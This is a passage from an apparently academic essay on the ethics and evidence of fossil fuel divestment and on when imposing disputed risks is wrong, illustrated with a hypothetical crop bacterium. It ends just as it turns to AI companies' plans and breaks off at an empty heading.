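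- Power: a university can't pass laws, but it controls its endowment and influences public opinion.
- Privilege: fossil fuel profits help to pay its costs, while other people suffer most of the damage.
- Interest: it exists to prepare students for the future, so it has a stake in what that future is like.
- Collective ability: students and staff already have committees through which they can decide things together.

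A university has this responsibility even if its own sale changes nothing, since Young never expected one participant to change the system. The responsibility would disappear if the whole movement changed nothing. In *Going Fossil Free* (2017), Godoy contrasts this responsibility with complicity, which a person can escape by withdrawing. On his account, a university that quietly sells its shares and does nothing else has not met its responsibility.

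The last ground is profiting from a wrong, which is the one in the campaign's slogan. Godoy defends a version of it, according to which people ought to give up a privilege linked to harm if they can do so without great sacrifice, whether or not this helps anyone. Cambridge expected full divestment to cost about £40 million a year, so a university in its position could claim that the sacrifice would be too great for the principle to apply.

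Selling the shares also does not end the profit. The $100 price of each share reflects the profits that investors expect from oil the company has not yet sold, so a university that sells at the market price takes its part of those profits in advance. It does give up its interest in the plan's success. While it held the shares, it stood to gain if governments failed to limit emissions and to lose if they acted. Torcello describes this as a bet on people's refusal or inability to demand responsible decisions. For an ordinary shareholder, this interest seems the most secure of the five grounds, because it depends only on whether an institution should want, as an investor, what it opposes in everything else it does.

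Critics also call divestment inconsistent. Some argue that if owning the shares is wrong, a university that sells them is only passing the wrong to someone else. That would be a good objection if owning oil shares were like owning a slave, because a repentant slave owner should free the slave, not sell him. It is weaker if the wrong lies in an institution's choice to profit from oil, since a pension fund that buys the shares makes its own choice. Among universities that refused to divest, Quigley and colleagues also found the argument that it is hypocritical for an institution to sell its oil shares while it still burns oil. But the campaign objects to producing more fuel than people can safely burn, and a university can agree with that while burning fuel to heat its laboratories.

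### New shares, bonds and loans

The answer changes when the company itself receives the money.

| Transaction | Who receives the money | What happens if an investor stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Buying existing shares | The previous owner | The share price may fall slightly |
| Buying newly issued shares | The company | It has to find another buyer, perhaps at a lower price |
| Buying newly issued bonds | The company, which repays it with interest | It has to find another lender, and again when it needs to replace the bonds |
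| Making a bank loan | The company, which repays it with interest | It has to find another bank willing to take the risk |

Fossil fuel companies raise most of their new money from bonds and bank loans, according to Quigley and colleagues. State-owned oil companies, which hold most of the reserves, also sell bonds to outside investors, though few sell many shares. An investor who refuses to buy new bonds can therefore withhold money from companies that selling shares would never affect. The campaign first targeted university endowments, which mostly trade existing shares and so had the least financial power over the industry.

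Even new money may be easy to replace. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that if a project is profitable, plenty of other investors will step in to fund it. Plantinga and Scholtens (2023), in their research review *The finance perspective on fossil fuel divestment*, say that a boycott of newly issued shares can leave a project short of money and force the company to cancel it. Either can be right, depending on the project. If lenders demand an extra percentage point of interest, an oil field that should earn 20% a year will still be worth drilling, but one that barely makes a profit will not.

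Whether someone else would have lent the money matters less for complicity. A bank that finances a new oil or gas field pays for the drilling and knows what the field is for, so by Lepora and Goodin's test it contributes to whatever wrong the company does there.

### Does selling make it dearer to raise money?

A company's cost of capital is the return investors demand for putting money into it. If ethical investors sell, the share price has to fall until other investors want their shares, and those buyers earn a higher return on what they paid. The company will have to offer new investors that higher return too, so some of its planned projects may no longer be worth the cost.

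Berk and van Binsbergen calculated the size of this effect from three quantities. Socially conscious investors owned less than 2% of US stock market wealth, they avoided about a quarter of companies, and the shares of those companies rose and fell very closely with the rest of the market. The third matters most, because when two groups of shares behave alike, other investors will swap one for the other in return for a tiny discount. In their model, the cost of capital rose by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point. On a $10 billion project, that is about $440,000 a year, compared with the $800 million a year the project must already earn if investors expect an 8% return.

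The estimate depends on how many investors count as ethical. In an interview for Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*, Berk said that an earlier version of the calculation gave 0.35 basis points, or 8 with a trade group's much more generous count. On the same project, 8 basis points would cost $8 million a year, which is still small. The two professors estimate that ethical investors would need to own more than 80% of the market to have a substantial effect. They also tested the prediction on companies that entered or left the FTSE USA 4 Good Index, which the world's largest social index fund follows, and found that the changes had little effect on share prices.

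Some other research finds a much bigger gap in the cost of capital between clean and dirty companies. Hartzmark and Shue (2023), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, cite a study of what managers told analysts in quarterly conference calls. Between 2016 and 2021, managers of high-emitting firms came to believe their cost of capital had risen by 2.6 percentage points relative to low-emitting firms. That is almost 600 times the effect in Berk and van Binsbergen's model. But investors may also have demanded higher returns because they expected carbon taxes or falling demand, so we can't attribute the whole gap to divestment. The studies that Plantinga and Scholtens reviewed generally found that divestment had a real but very small effect on the cost of capital and no significant effect on emissions.

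### What would companies do if money cost more?

Hartzmark and Shue found that more expensive capital pushes companies in the wrong direction on emissions, contrary to what campaigners might assume. They ranked firms by greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of revenue and compared the top fifth ("brown" firms) with the bottom fifth ("green" firms). The average brown firm emitted 261 times as much per dollar as the average green one. The researchers then looked at how emissions changed after financing costs changed.

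Isolating that change is difficult because a firm that cuts its emissions may also be better run. One test therefore used the returns of other firms in the same industry, which affect how easily a company can borrow but shouldn't be affected by its own emissions. Another used shifts in investors' appetite for dividends. Across the tests, brown firms polluted more per dollar when money was tight and less when it was cheap, while green firms hardly changed.

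They argue that cleaner production costs a lot now and pays off later. When capital is expensive, a firm prefers projects that bring in cash quickly, and those tend to be the dirty ones it already runs. Their example is Martin Marietta, a building materials company that spent heavily on cleaner methods and cut its emissions per tonne of cement from 0.84 tonnes in 2016 to 0.77 in 2019. If it had been struggling to survive, it might have put off the work. They also cite research showing that oil and gas firms in financial distress bring forward drilling in existing fields.

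This is a serious objection to selling shares to make companies cleaner. It is less damaging to the campaign against fossil fuels, for two reasons. First, the study counts only emissions from a firm's own operations and the energy it buys, so an oil company could look cleaner by running its refineries more efficiently and still drill every field it planned. Second, Hartzmark and Shue accept that raising the cost of capital is not counterproductive if the aim is to shrink the brown firms, as it is for the campaign. The 2026 version of their paper describes a "counterproductive channel" within such strategies, which leaves open that other effects might outweigh it.

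These two findings weaken each other when critics cite both. If selling shares barely affects the cost of capital, it can't make companies much dirtier either.

### Does the industry raise less money?

In *Does the fossil fuel divestment movement impact new oil and gas fundraising?*, Cojoianu, Ascui and colleagues (2021) studied new money raised through bank loans and issues of shares and bonds in 33 countries from 2000 to 2015. They compared it with the assets of institutions in each country that had pledged to divest. Where pledges grew, domestic oil and gas companies raised less. In a 2019 draft of the study, the link was strongest for pledges by governments.

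This evidence suggests a link but doesn't prove that the pledges caused the fall. A country in which many institutions promise to divest probably also has voters who dislike oil and politicians ready to regulate it. Some of the money may also have moved abroad, since Cojoianu and colleagues found that banks in countries with strict environmental policies provided more finance to foreign oil and gas companies. Francisco Ascui, one of the team, told the University of Edinburgh Business School (2021) that the movement was having an effect, but not nearly enough. Worldwide, oil and gas finance had still grown by more than 8% a year since 2008.

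The best evidence that withdrawing money can work comes from banks. Green and Vallee (2025), in *Measurement and effects of bank exit policies*, studied banks that had promised to stop financing coal. Companies that depended on those banks mostly failed to replace the lost funding, and they were more likely to close their coal power plants. ECGI's *The Invisible Hand Bids Adieu to Coal*, a summary of an earlier version, adds that the companies did not make up for the lost loans by issuing shares. Green and Vallee now estimate that the policies cut emissions by 0.62 gigatonnes, down from about one gigatonne in their January 2024 draft. That is roughly five days of global emissions, but it is measurable and came from the decisions of a limited number of lenders.

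Coal companies probably struggled because a bank is harder to replace than a shareholder. Anyone can buy a share in seconds, while a new bank has to investigate the borrower and accept damage to its reputation.

Not every bank policy works. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) found that banks' promises to limit loans for mountaintop removal, the kind of coal mining that the Swarthmore students saw in West Virginia, led on average to no meaningful change in lending or mining. Large banks and banks under media pressure were more likely to cut their loans. The researchers suspect that banks made the promises under pressure and to improve their image. The largest banks also committed $906 billion to fossil fuel companies in one year, 8% more than the year before, according to a count by campaign groups reported by Common Dreams.

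Naef and Trouvé (2025), in *Divestment from fossil fuels*, collected 30 million records of investors' shareholdings in the 312 largest fossil fuel companies. They found that some universities, religious organisations and public bodies had divested, but that large investors who sold in the short term did so mainly because commodity prices had changed.

### Stigma, and the charge that it is only a gesture

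Other campaigners shared McKibben's aim of weakening the companies politically. Brett Fleishman, an analyst at 350.org, told IR Impact's *Divestment campaign update* (2015) that the main aim was to stigmatise the industry and make room for restrictive laws. The political scientist David Victor called divestment "a symbolic sideshow". Franta (2016) replied in *Get Carbon Off Campus* that Victor had misunderstood its purpose. He argued that a demand involving real money forces an institution to state its moral position, and that doing this repeatedly changes what people consider acceptable.

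On this account, the university's $1 million sale doesn't change the company's bank balance, but it makes it a little harder for a politician to take the company's donations or for a graduate to take a job there. Over time, the industry finds it harder to block a carbon tax. The announcement matters more than the sale, so a university that sells without telling anyone loses its chance to have this effect.

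The evidence for this is suggestive. The researcher Noam Bergman concluded in 2018 that moving money had small direct effects, but that the movement had changed public debate by linking finance to climate change and making people question the industry's legitimacy and prospects. ECGI's *Divestment more than just selling shares* describes an attempt to measure the effect with Twitter data. Among more than 1,700 divestment announcements, the widely shared ones were associated with lower share prices for high-carbon companies. S&P Global reported that Shell listed the campaign in an annual report as a risk that could have a "material adverse effect" on its share price and access to capital.

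None of this evidence separates the campaign's effect from that of other events. People may share a divestment announcement because climate change is already in the news, and the same news could lower share prices. Companies also list many risks in annual reports to protect themselves from lawsuits. *Divestment may burst the carbon bubble if investors' beliefs tip* (2019) offers a theoretical case for a sudden effect, using a computer model in which share prices can collapse once investors come to expect strict climate policy. The model holds fuel prices constant, gives every investor the same wealth and leaves out state-owned reserves, so it only illustrates how a collapse could start.

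In *On the ethics of fossil fuel divestment*, Mike Hulme, a geographer who argued against divestment at King's College London, argues that the campaign is a gesture. If every university sold its shares, he says, other investors would quickly take their place. He also thinks shaming companies is too easy. It lets people feel blameless while they still depend on an energy system that has done a great deal of good, he argues, and it distracts from deeper injustices.

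The point about other investors doesn't answer Franta, whose argument didn't depend on the money. The point about easy moralism is better, since stigma could replace harder political work. But Hulme's experience suggests stigma can also start that work. He credits the debate at King's with leading the college to begin selling its holdings in the dirtiest fuels, and because of it he was also invited to advise the Church of England on the subject.

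Stigma also has a moral downside. Drew Faust, then president of Harvard, warned against using the endowment in ways that would make the university look like a political actor. Godoy replies that the campaign has already made the holdings political, so a university also sends a message by keeping them. That is true but not enough for his argument, because a university could refuse to divest on the ground that it takes no position on any investment. Its message would then be about universities rather than oil.

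### Does a seller throw away a vote?

Berk and van Binsbergen argue that divestment is a counterproductive way to control a company, because the investors who care most about the harm give up their votes by selling to investors who care less. They recommend buying shares and voting, which needs less money than a boycott because a majority of the votes is enough to replace the directors.

Some evidence supports this. DW describes a US study in which firms' emissions fell when green funds bought more of their shares, though the funds may just be good at choosing firms that are about to improve. In 2017, ExxonMobil's shareholders voted, against the company's wishes, for a report on how climate policy would affect its business. According to Hulme, the Church of England group he advised helped prompt that resolution. Torcello points out that the vote was not binding, and doubts that investors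 would have pressed the company at all if campaigns had not already made its shares disreputable. If he is right, investors who sell their shares and investors who keep them and vote help each other.

Shareholder voting has a poor record of changing a company's main business. Plantinga and Scholtens found no evidence that engagement with fossil fuel companies had reduced emissions, and Quigley and colleagues concluded in 2020 that neither engagement nor divestment had materially changed how the companies operated or spent their money. In 2025, seven large oil companies cut their low-carbon spending by almost two-thirds, according to Holder's *Oil and gas majors slashed low carbon spending by 65 per cent*.

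An investor can also sell most of its shares and still have a say in the company. Plantinga and Scholtens note that in the United States a holding of $2,000 can be enough to propose a resolution. Our university could sell $998,000 of its shares, announce why, and keep the rest so that it can continue to question the company at the annual meeting. Anyone who objects to ownership as such would still object to the remaining shares, but the university would receive very little of the company's profit.

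### Can an investor share in a wrong that has not happened yet?

An oil field that a company approves today may do most of its damage after 2050. It is too early to say that the company's shareholders are causing harm, because the oil is still underground and may never be extracted. To appeal to the duty not to cause harm at this stage, campaigners have to argue that exposing people to danger is wrong even before anyone is hurt.

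Duties to prevent harm avoid this difficulty because they are strongest before the harm occurs, when there is still something to prevent. However, they depend on divestment having some effect. Godoy describes shared responsibility as forward-looking for the same reason. Its purpose is to change a system, which is a separate task from assigning blame for the past.

Shareholders can profit from a planned wrong before anyone carries it out. If an oil company announces a large discovery and its share price rises from $100 to $110, our university's holding gains $100,000 before any of that oil is extracted. If it is wrong to profit from the eventual harm, it is hard to see why profiting in advance would be any better.

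Complicity is the difficult case. Suppose a woman lends her van to a man who has told her he will use it to rob a bank, and the police stop him on the way. On one view she is not complicit in a robbery, because none took place. On another she is already at fault, because she knowingly supported a plan to commit one. English law recognises both ideas. A person who helps with a robbery is guilty of it as an accessory only if someone commits it, but the Serious Crime Act 2007 makes it an offence to assist a crime even if it never takes place.

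Even on the stricter view, an investor can be complicit today if the company has already done something wrong. The harm from a new field comes later, but the company approves the field, borrows the money and drills the wells now. If those acts are wrong because of the danger they create, a bank that finances them contributes to a wrong already done, even though nobody has suffered from it yet. A shareholder who bought shares from another investor has not financed those acts, and is complicit only if voting for the directors or taking a share of the gains counts as taking part in the wrong.

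## Can a plan be wrong when the harm is uncertain?

A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still done something wrong, because he exposed other people to a chance of harm. Philosophers call this risk imposition. If a company's plan can be wrong in the same way, critics can object before it causes any harm. But a sober driver also exposes pedestrians to a small chance of death, and hardly anyone thinks she should stay at home. Critics therefore have to explain which risks are wrong to impose, and their explanation has to apply even when experts disagree about how big the risk is.

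### Certain, uncertain and disputed harms

Sometimes people call a harm uncertain only because they don't know who the victims will be. If a dairy sells a million bottles of milk and knows that ten contain poison, no particular customer is likely to die, but some customers almost certainly will. Much of the harm from warming is like this. Nobody can name the people who will die in the heatwaves of 2040, but there will be some. Henry Shue, in *Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities*, objects to talking about climate change as if it were only a risk. Rainfall and storms have already changed, and the seas will rise as water warms and ice melts.

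With other harms, experts don't know whether the harm will happen but broadly agree on the odds. Examples include exceeding 2°C on a given carbon budget and extreme warming. According to Kemp and colleagues, if greenhouse gases reached 700 parts per million, the planet would have about a 10% chance of warming by more than 6°C. Decision theorists call this "risk". They reserve "uncertainty" for cases in which people know what might happen but can't give it a meaningful probability, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains.

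The hardest cases are those in which experts dispute the probability of harm. One careful scientist might put it at one in 10,000 and another at one in ten, with no record of past cases to settle the disagreement. The closest example in climate science is runaway warming, in which thawing ground or seabed releases so much methane that people can no longer stop the process. McKinnon treats such catastrophes as scientifically plausible but doesn't think anyone can assign them a probability. Experts disagree about the danger from advanced AI in this way too.

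Disagreement among experts about the chance of harm is different from agreement on a wide range. If every expert puts the chance between 1% and 20%, they agree about how much they know. But if half of them say 0.01% and half say 10%, at least one group is misjudging the evidence, and an outsider has to act without knowing which.

Some disputes are also fake. In *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action* (2015), Henry Shue notes that much of the doubt about climate change in American politics was "manufactured", a term he takes from the political theorist Steve Vanderheiden. So an investor who hears that experts disagree should ask who the experts are and who pays them.

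### Harvard's standard for tobacco

Harvard, a large investor, sold all its tobacco shares in 1990 and gave the risk of harm as its reason. According to Project Syndicate, Harvard's president, Derek Bok, said the university did not want to own part of any company that made much of its money by exposing people to "a substantial and unjustified risk of harm".

Bok's standard is about risk, so a company could fail it before its product had hurt anyone. Under the University of Toronto's policy, the test was whether a company was doing "social injury", so Bok's wording is much better suited to a charge about future harm.

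But the US Surgeon General had reported in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, and by 1990 the link between smoking and disease was well established, so Harvard was not judging a disputed risk. Any one smoker might avoid disease, but a great many would get sick, which put the tobacco companies in the same position as the dairy. Harvard wrote to the companies before it sold its shares, and they either didn't respond or challenged the evidence. Those challenges came from companies defending their own product, not from independent experts. Critics can use Harvard's wording, but the tobacco decision is little precedent for applying it when independent experts disagree.

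The wording also leaves open whether a "substantial" risk is a likely one or an unlikely one that would do enormous damage. Bok's statement does not explain what would justify a risk, either. Philosophers have offered several answers, which are easiest to compare on a single case.

Suppose a company has engineered a soil bacterium that lets wheat and rice make their own fertiliser. If it works, it will save a million people a year from starvation for 30 years. But some biologists fear it could spread out of control and destroy staple crops everywhere, causing a famine that would kill 5 billion of the world's 8 billion people. Their estimates of the chance of this range from 0.01% to 10%. The company plans to release the bacterium next spring.

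### Weighing the expected harm

In professional risk analysis, according to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, "risk" often means the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by how bad it would be. On this account, the company may release the bacterium if the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm. Counting only lives, and writing *p* for the chance of catastrophe, the condition is:

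$$(1-p) \times 30\text{ million} > p \times 5\text{ billion}$$

The two sides are equal when *p* is about 0.6%. Below that the company may go ahead, and above it the company should stop.

| Chance of catastrophe | Where the figure comes from | Expected deaths | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | The lowest estimate | 500,000 | Release |
| 0.3% | Geometric average of the lowest and highest | 16 million | Release |
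| 0.6% | The break-even point | 30 million | Either |
| 5% | Ordinary average of the lowest and highest | 250 million | Stop |
| 10% | The highest estimate | 500 million | Stop |

Whether the project is permissible depends on how we average the experts' estimates. It is wrong if we use the ordinary average, but permissible if we use the geometric average, which some forecasters prefer when estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

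It is more useful to ask how likely the pessimists are to be right. Suppose the true figure is either 10% or 0.01%. Then anyone who gives the pessimists more than about a 6% chance of being right should want the company to stop, because that is enough to bring the overall chance of catastrophe to 0.6%. I think the most important result of the expected-harm account is that the project's opponents only have to show that it would be unreasonable to be 94% sure the pessimists are wrong, which they can do without winning the argument among the biologists.

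The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson warns against this kind of calculation. He calls treating real decisions like casino bets with known odds the "tuxedo fallacy". He is right that the 6% has no more scientific support than the estimates it is meant to combine. But a company that releases the bacterium is also betting that the pessimists are wrong, even if it never estimates the probability.

Another objection is that the calculation ignores who bears the risk and who benefits. Shue points out that a person may reasonably choose the dangers of climbing a mountain but may not impose them on someone else. If the company endangered only volunteers, the expected deaths would be the same, but the plan would surely be easier to defend.

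### A right not to be put at risk

Hansson's own account starts from the person who is exposed. He argues that everyone has a prima facie right not to be put at risk, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. It can be overridden if two conditions are met:

1. The exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking.
2. That system works to the advantage of the person exposed.

Road traffic can pass this test. A sober driver puts me in some danger, but I may drive too, and I benefit from living in a society with ambulances and delivery vans. A drunk driver imposes more than his share of the risk and gives me nothing in return.

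The legal philosopher John Oberdiek, who also defends a right of this kind, argues that a risk can wrong someone it never harms by reducing their autonomy. Someone who sets hidden traps on a path narrows where I can safely walk, even if I happen to step between them. On this view, they wrong me when they set the traps.

Whether the bacterium satisfies Hansson's conditions depends on whose estimate of the risk is right. Suppose 600 million people are short of food, so that each has a 5% chance of being among the 30 million saved. A catastrophe would kill five people in eight. If the pessimists are right that the chance of catastrophe is 10%, each hungry person has about a 6% chance of dying from the project, slightly more than the chance that it saves her. If the optimists are right that it is 0.01%, her chance of dying from the project is about one in 16,000, far lower than her chance of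 being saved. A well-fed person in Canada faces the same risk of death but gets little from the project except cheaper bread. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the project is bad for him. If it is 0.01%, his risk of death is roughly half an average American's yearly risk of dying on the roads, and he might accept it as part of a system in which others accept risks for his sake.

This account therefore doesn't avoid the dispute about probability. Unlike the expected-harm account, though, it requires the company to be able to justify the project to each group it endangers. That requirement is hardest to meet for people not yet born, who can't take part in an exchange of risks. Ekeli suggests that it is prima facie wrong to impose a risk on future generations if, among other conditions, the risk threatens their ability to meet their physiological needs. Caney similarly objects that the benefits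 of continuing to burn fossil fuels go almost entirely to the people taking the gamble, while the losses would fall mostly on people who are already poor.

The usual objection to a right against risk is that it would forbid ordinary life, since almost anything I do might hurt somebody. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two replies. One is that a risk violates the right only above some threshold. The other is that the right isn't absolute, but anyone who infringes it owes compensation. These replies work for traffic but not well for the bacterium, because applying a threshold requires knowing the probability of harm, which is in dispute, and nobody could compensate five billion dead people.

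### Avoiding the worst outcome

Under a precautionary principle, people should guard against some harms before anyone has proved they will happen. Governments endorsed a mild version at the 1992 UN conference in Rio de Janeiro, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This rules out one bad excuse for doing nothing, but doesn't settle what to do about the bacterium.

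Stephen Gardiner offers a more definite rule in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). It uses maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule maximin is far too timid. It prefers an option that pays either 7 or 6 to one that pays either 15 or 5, even if the 5 is very unlikely. Gardiner, adapting John Rawls, therefore applies it only when four conditions hold:

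1. The decision-makers can't know how likely the outcomes are, or their knowledge is at best extremely insecure.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

The worst outcome of releasing the bacterium is five billion deaths, and the worst outcome of keeping it in the laboratory is 30 million, so maximin rules out releasing it. The first condition seems to hold, because the estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. The third holds too, and the fourth probably does if the pessimists are competent biologists with reasons for their fear.

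The second condition is hard to meet here because the project would save 30 million lives, and nobody should care little about those. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets this condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. Five billion deaths might well be such an outcome. But the people who would starve without the bacterium could answer that their guaranteed minimum is death. Gardiner's principle would apply much more clearly if the project only made comfortable people richer.

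The rule also gives an odd result when its first condition stops being met. If the biologists all came to agree on a 0.3% chance of catastrophe, maximin would no longer apply, and the expected-harm account would allow the release. Better evidence could therefore lead us to permit a project we had forbidden, even though the danger had turned out to be well above the optimists' estimate. This is consistent, because we would also know that the danger was far below 10%. But it does mean that Gardiner's principle offers little guidance on the parts of the climate case where scientists agree on the odds.

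Philosophers dispute whether precaution can be a rule of this kind. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's principle matches our intuitions about the main cases, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation do better. Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that any serious version of the principle is logically inconsistent with reasonable conditions on rational choice. Alan Randall replied that Peterson had assumed people could list every outcome and compare their likelihoods, which they can't do in the cases the principle is for. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends Peterson's results to such cases, so Randall's reply may no longer be enough. These results count against precaution as a formal rule for every decision, but much less against the weaker principle that certain facts are enough to require action.

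### Shue's three conditions

Henry Shue's principle is of that modest kind. He holds that people ought to act promptly and vigorously, without knowing the exact probability, when three conditions hold together:

1. Massive loss: the possible losses are massive.
2. Threshold likelihood: the losses are significantly likely, even if nobody can specify a precise probability, because (a) the mechanism that would produce them is well understood and (b) the conditions for that mechanism to work are accumulating.
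3. Non-excessive costs: preventing the losses does not cost too much, given both the size of the losses and the other demands on the same resources.

*Uncertainty as the Reason for Action* describes the second condition as an "anti-paranoia requirement". If all the oxygen in the air burst into flame it would be a disaster, but nobody knows of any mechanism that could make it happen, so nobody has to guard against it. Once a mechanism is known and the conditions for it are developing, Shue thinks the exact probability hardly matters. People should then make the loss as unlikely as they can, until further steps cost too much or they find compelling evidence that the danger was low all along. He also rejects the assumption that an unknown probability must be small, since we may be unable to know a probability for many reasons other than its size.

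The threat climate change poses to harvests and coastal cities easily meets the first two conditions. Scientists understand how carbon dioxide warms the planet and can measure its buildup. Shue thought the third condition was also met, because much of the world's energy goes to waste and luxuries. But he was originally reluctant to apply the argument to the most extreme events, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, because the conditions for them did not yet seem to be accumulating. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change considered that collapse unlikely in the 21st century.

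Two studies in 2014 changed his mind by convincing him that the collapse was already irreversible, although most of it would take another 200 or 300 years. He may have been convinced too quickly, since the title of one study says only that a collapse is "potentially under way", and only in the basin of a single glacier. But he drew a lesson that doesn't depend on the ice sheet: the last chance to prevent a disaster can come long before the disaster. People who wait for experts to agree may miss that chance.

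The bacterium is a good test of the second condition because the size of the estimates doesn't decide whether the condition is met. If the pessimists can explain, gene by gene, how the bacterium would kill wheat, and it has already turned up outside the trial fields, the condition is met even if most biologists still say 0.01%. It is not met if the pessimists can only say that living things are unpredictable and that 10% feels about right. Shue's account is therefore the most useful of the four in a dispute, since both sides can use it to work out what evidence to look for.

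Shue's third condition could still permit the project. He says that if fighting climate change meant abandoning the 18 million people who die of starvation each year, we should not spend the money on the climate, though he adds that the two aims need not compete. So a great deal depends on whether governments could feed the hungry some other way, such as with ordinary fertiliser and food aid. If they could, keeping the bacterium in the laboratory would cost only money. Otherwise, a million more people would die each year, and Shue's conditions may not require the company to stop.

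The three conditions are sufficient to require action, but Shue doesn't claim they are necessary. A plan that fails one of them might still be wrong for another reason. For example, if nobody understands how the bacterium behaves, the second condition isn't met, but that ignorance doesn't count in the company's favour.

### Would this forbid almost everything?

Almost any new product might conceivably lead to catastrophe, so critics say precaution would stop every invention. The expected-harm account avoids this result in most cases. If the chance of five billion deaths is one in a billion, the expected loss is five lives, and a project that saves millions should go ahead. The account runs into difficulty when people put no limit on the possible loss. If they count a quadrillion future people who would never live, the same one-in-a-billion chance gives an expected loss of a million lives.

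But the same reasoning can also support the opposite conclusion. Perhaps the bacterium has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a famine that would otherwise end humanity. If nobody can describe how either outcome would happen, there is no reason to give one more weight than the other. Shue requires a mechanism and Gardiner requires a realistic scenario, and these requirements rule out both possibilities.

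Physicists faced a similar worry before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, when they asked whether the explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. They investigated whether this was possible instead of dismissing the idea as absurd or abandoning the bomb, and calculated that any such reaction would lose heat faster than it produced it.

A one in 10,000 chance is also too large to ignore when five billion lives could be lost. If companies carried out 500 projects that each had a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 5%. A regulator who approved every project because its individual risk seemed negligible would be allowing a combined risk that few people would accept.

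### Delay has victims too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle contradicts itself. If it forbids anything that might endanger people, it forbids the bacterium but also forbids banning it, because people will starve without it. Ridley and Moellendorf raise the same kind of worry about abandoning fossil fuels too quickly.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Randall replies that Sunstein assumes any risk triggers the precautionary principle and that acting and not acting are about equally dangerous. Most formulations count only severe threats, and in practice one choice is often far more dangerous than the other. McKinnon compares the worst result of each choice on climate. Unnecessary precautions would waste money that could have done good elsewhere, but if we take none and the methane escapes, survival becomes difficult.

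This reply has some historical support. The philosopher Daniel Steel looked at cases that people cite as excessive precaution and found that often nobody had regulated anything. Where governments had, the rules were mostly limited and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin. Delays in dealing with real dangers such as asbestos, by contrast, did lasting harm. But Steel's cases can't show that banning something as valuable as our bacterium would do little harm, because records seldom include the people who die for lack of an invention.

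So it is better to count the deaths. Each year of delay means a million more. If a catastrophe would kill five billion people, a year of safety tests is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.02 percentage points. If the true chance is 10%, the tests only have to remove one five-hundredth of the danger. If it is 0.01%, even perfect tests would save an expected 500,000 lives while the delay led to a million deaths, and the company should release the bacterium now.

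This sum leaves out another advantage of delay. The company can still release the bacterium next year, but can never recall it once it's released. When people expect to learn more, economists give extra value to an option that keeps others open. But delay also does irreversible harm, because people starve to death in the meantime. The argument weakens with every year that the tests produce no new information, so it supports a pause for further testing far better than a permanent ban.

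### Is "plausible" too loose?

Several of these accounts require a threat to be credible, realistic or plausible, and critics complain that these words could describe nearly any threat. The philosopher David Resnik, who defends taking reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats, would judge plausibility by tests such as whether a hypothesis is coherent, explains the evidence and resembles things that have happened before. But he accepts that a threat can be plausible even if we think it almost impossible, which seems to prove the critics' point.

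Kemp and colleagues reject a minimum probability as arbitrary. They suggest that investors instead concentrate on plausible risks, meaning those in line with our background scientific and intellectual knowledge. Rare events with large effects shape the world, they argue, so a risk's impact matters as well as its probability. Probability estimates are also often incomplete. One analysis put the odds of an inadvertent nuclear conflict at 0.9%, but it left out deliberate first strikes and wars between other nuclear powers. An investor with a 1% threshold would have ignored nuclear war because the estimate omitted these scenarios.

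This is a good argument against a fixed threshold, and it is stronger when experts disagree about the probability. Whether the bacterium passed a 1% test would depend on which biologist the investor asked. But an investor can't decide how much to give up based on plausibility alone, because a 0.01% danger and a 10% danger can both be plausible and yet justify very different sacrifices.

We should use plausibility to decide which threats deserve attention. Resnik says the response should then be effective, proportional to the threat, realistic, cost-effective and consistent with how we treat other threats. A merely plausible danger from the bacterium might justify sealed greenhouses and independent tests. To justify stopping the project, we would need something closer to Shue's evidence of a working mechanism.

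### What a critic has to show

A critic who calls a disputed risk wrongful does not have to prove that the catastrophe is likely, or get the experts to agree on a number. But the disagreement doesn't make the case for her either. She has to show four things:

1. There is a credible way for the plan to cause the catastrophe, with some evidence that the conditions for it are appearing. A survey of worried experts is weaker evidence than an explanation of what they are worried about.
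2. The dismissive experts are not so clearly right that the danger can be ignored. How much doubt is enough depends on the stakes, and for the bacterium it was about 6%.
3. The plan exposes people who have not agreed to it and whose share of the benefits does not make up for the danger.
4. The company could reduce the danger at a cost that is not excessive, counting the people whom a delay would hurt. If the same benefits are available in a safer way, this is much easier to show.

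In 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, declared that whoever proposes a dangerous activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof. That standard is unreasonable if it means proving that a product will never cause a disaster, because no company can do that. But it would be equally unreasonable to expect outsiders to prove the danger when the company holds most of the data. A fair division is for the critic to establish the first point from what is publicly known, and for the company then to open its evidence to independent experts and explain why the people it endangers should accept the risk.

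## What do AI companies plan, and is there an agreed limit that the plans exceed?

The companies that develop the most capable AI systems plan to automate AI research, and some of them aim for systems that outperform people at nearly everything. Many researchers fear that people could lose control of such systems. But governments have not agreed on a limit for AI like the 2°C limit on warming, so nobody can calculate how far the companies' plans exceed one. The divestment argument therefore needs a different second premise if it is to apply to AI companies.

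### What the companies say they will build

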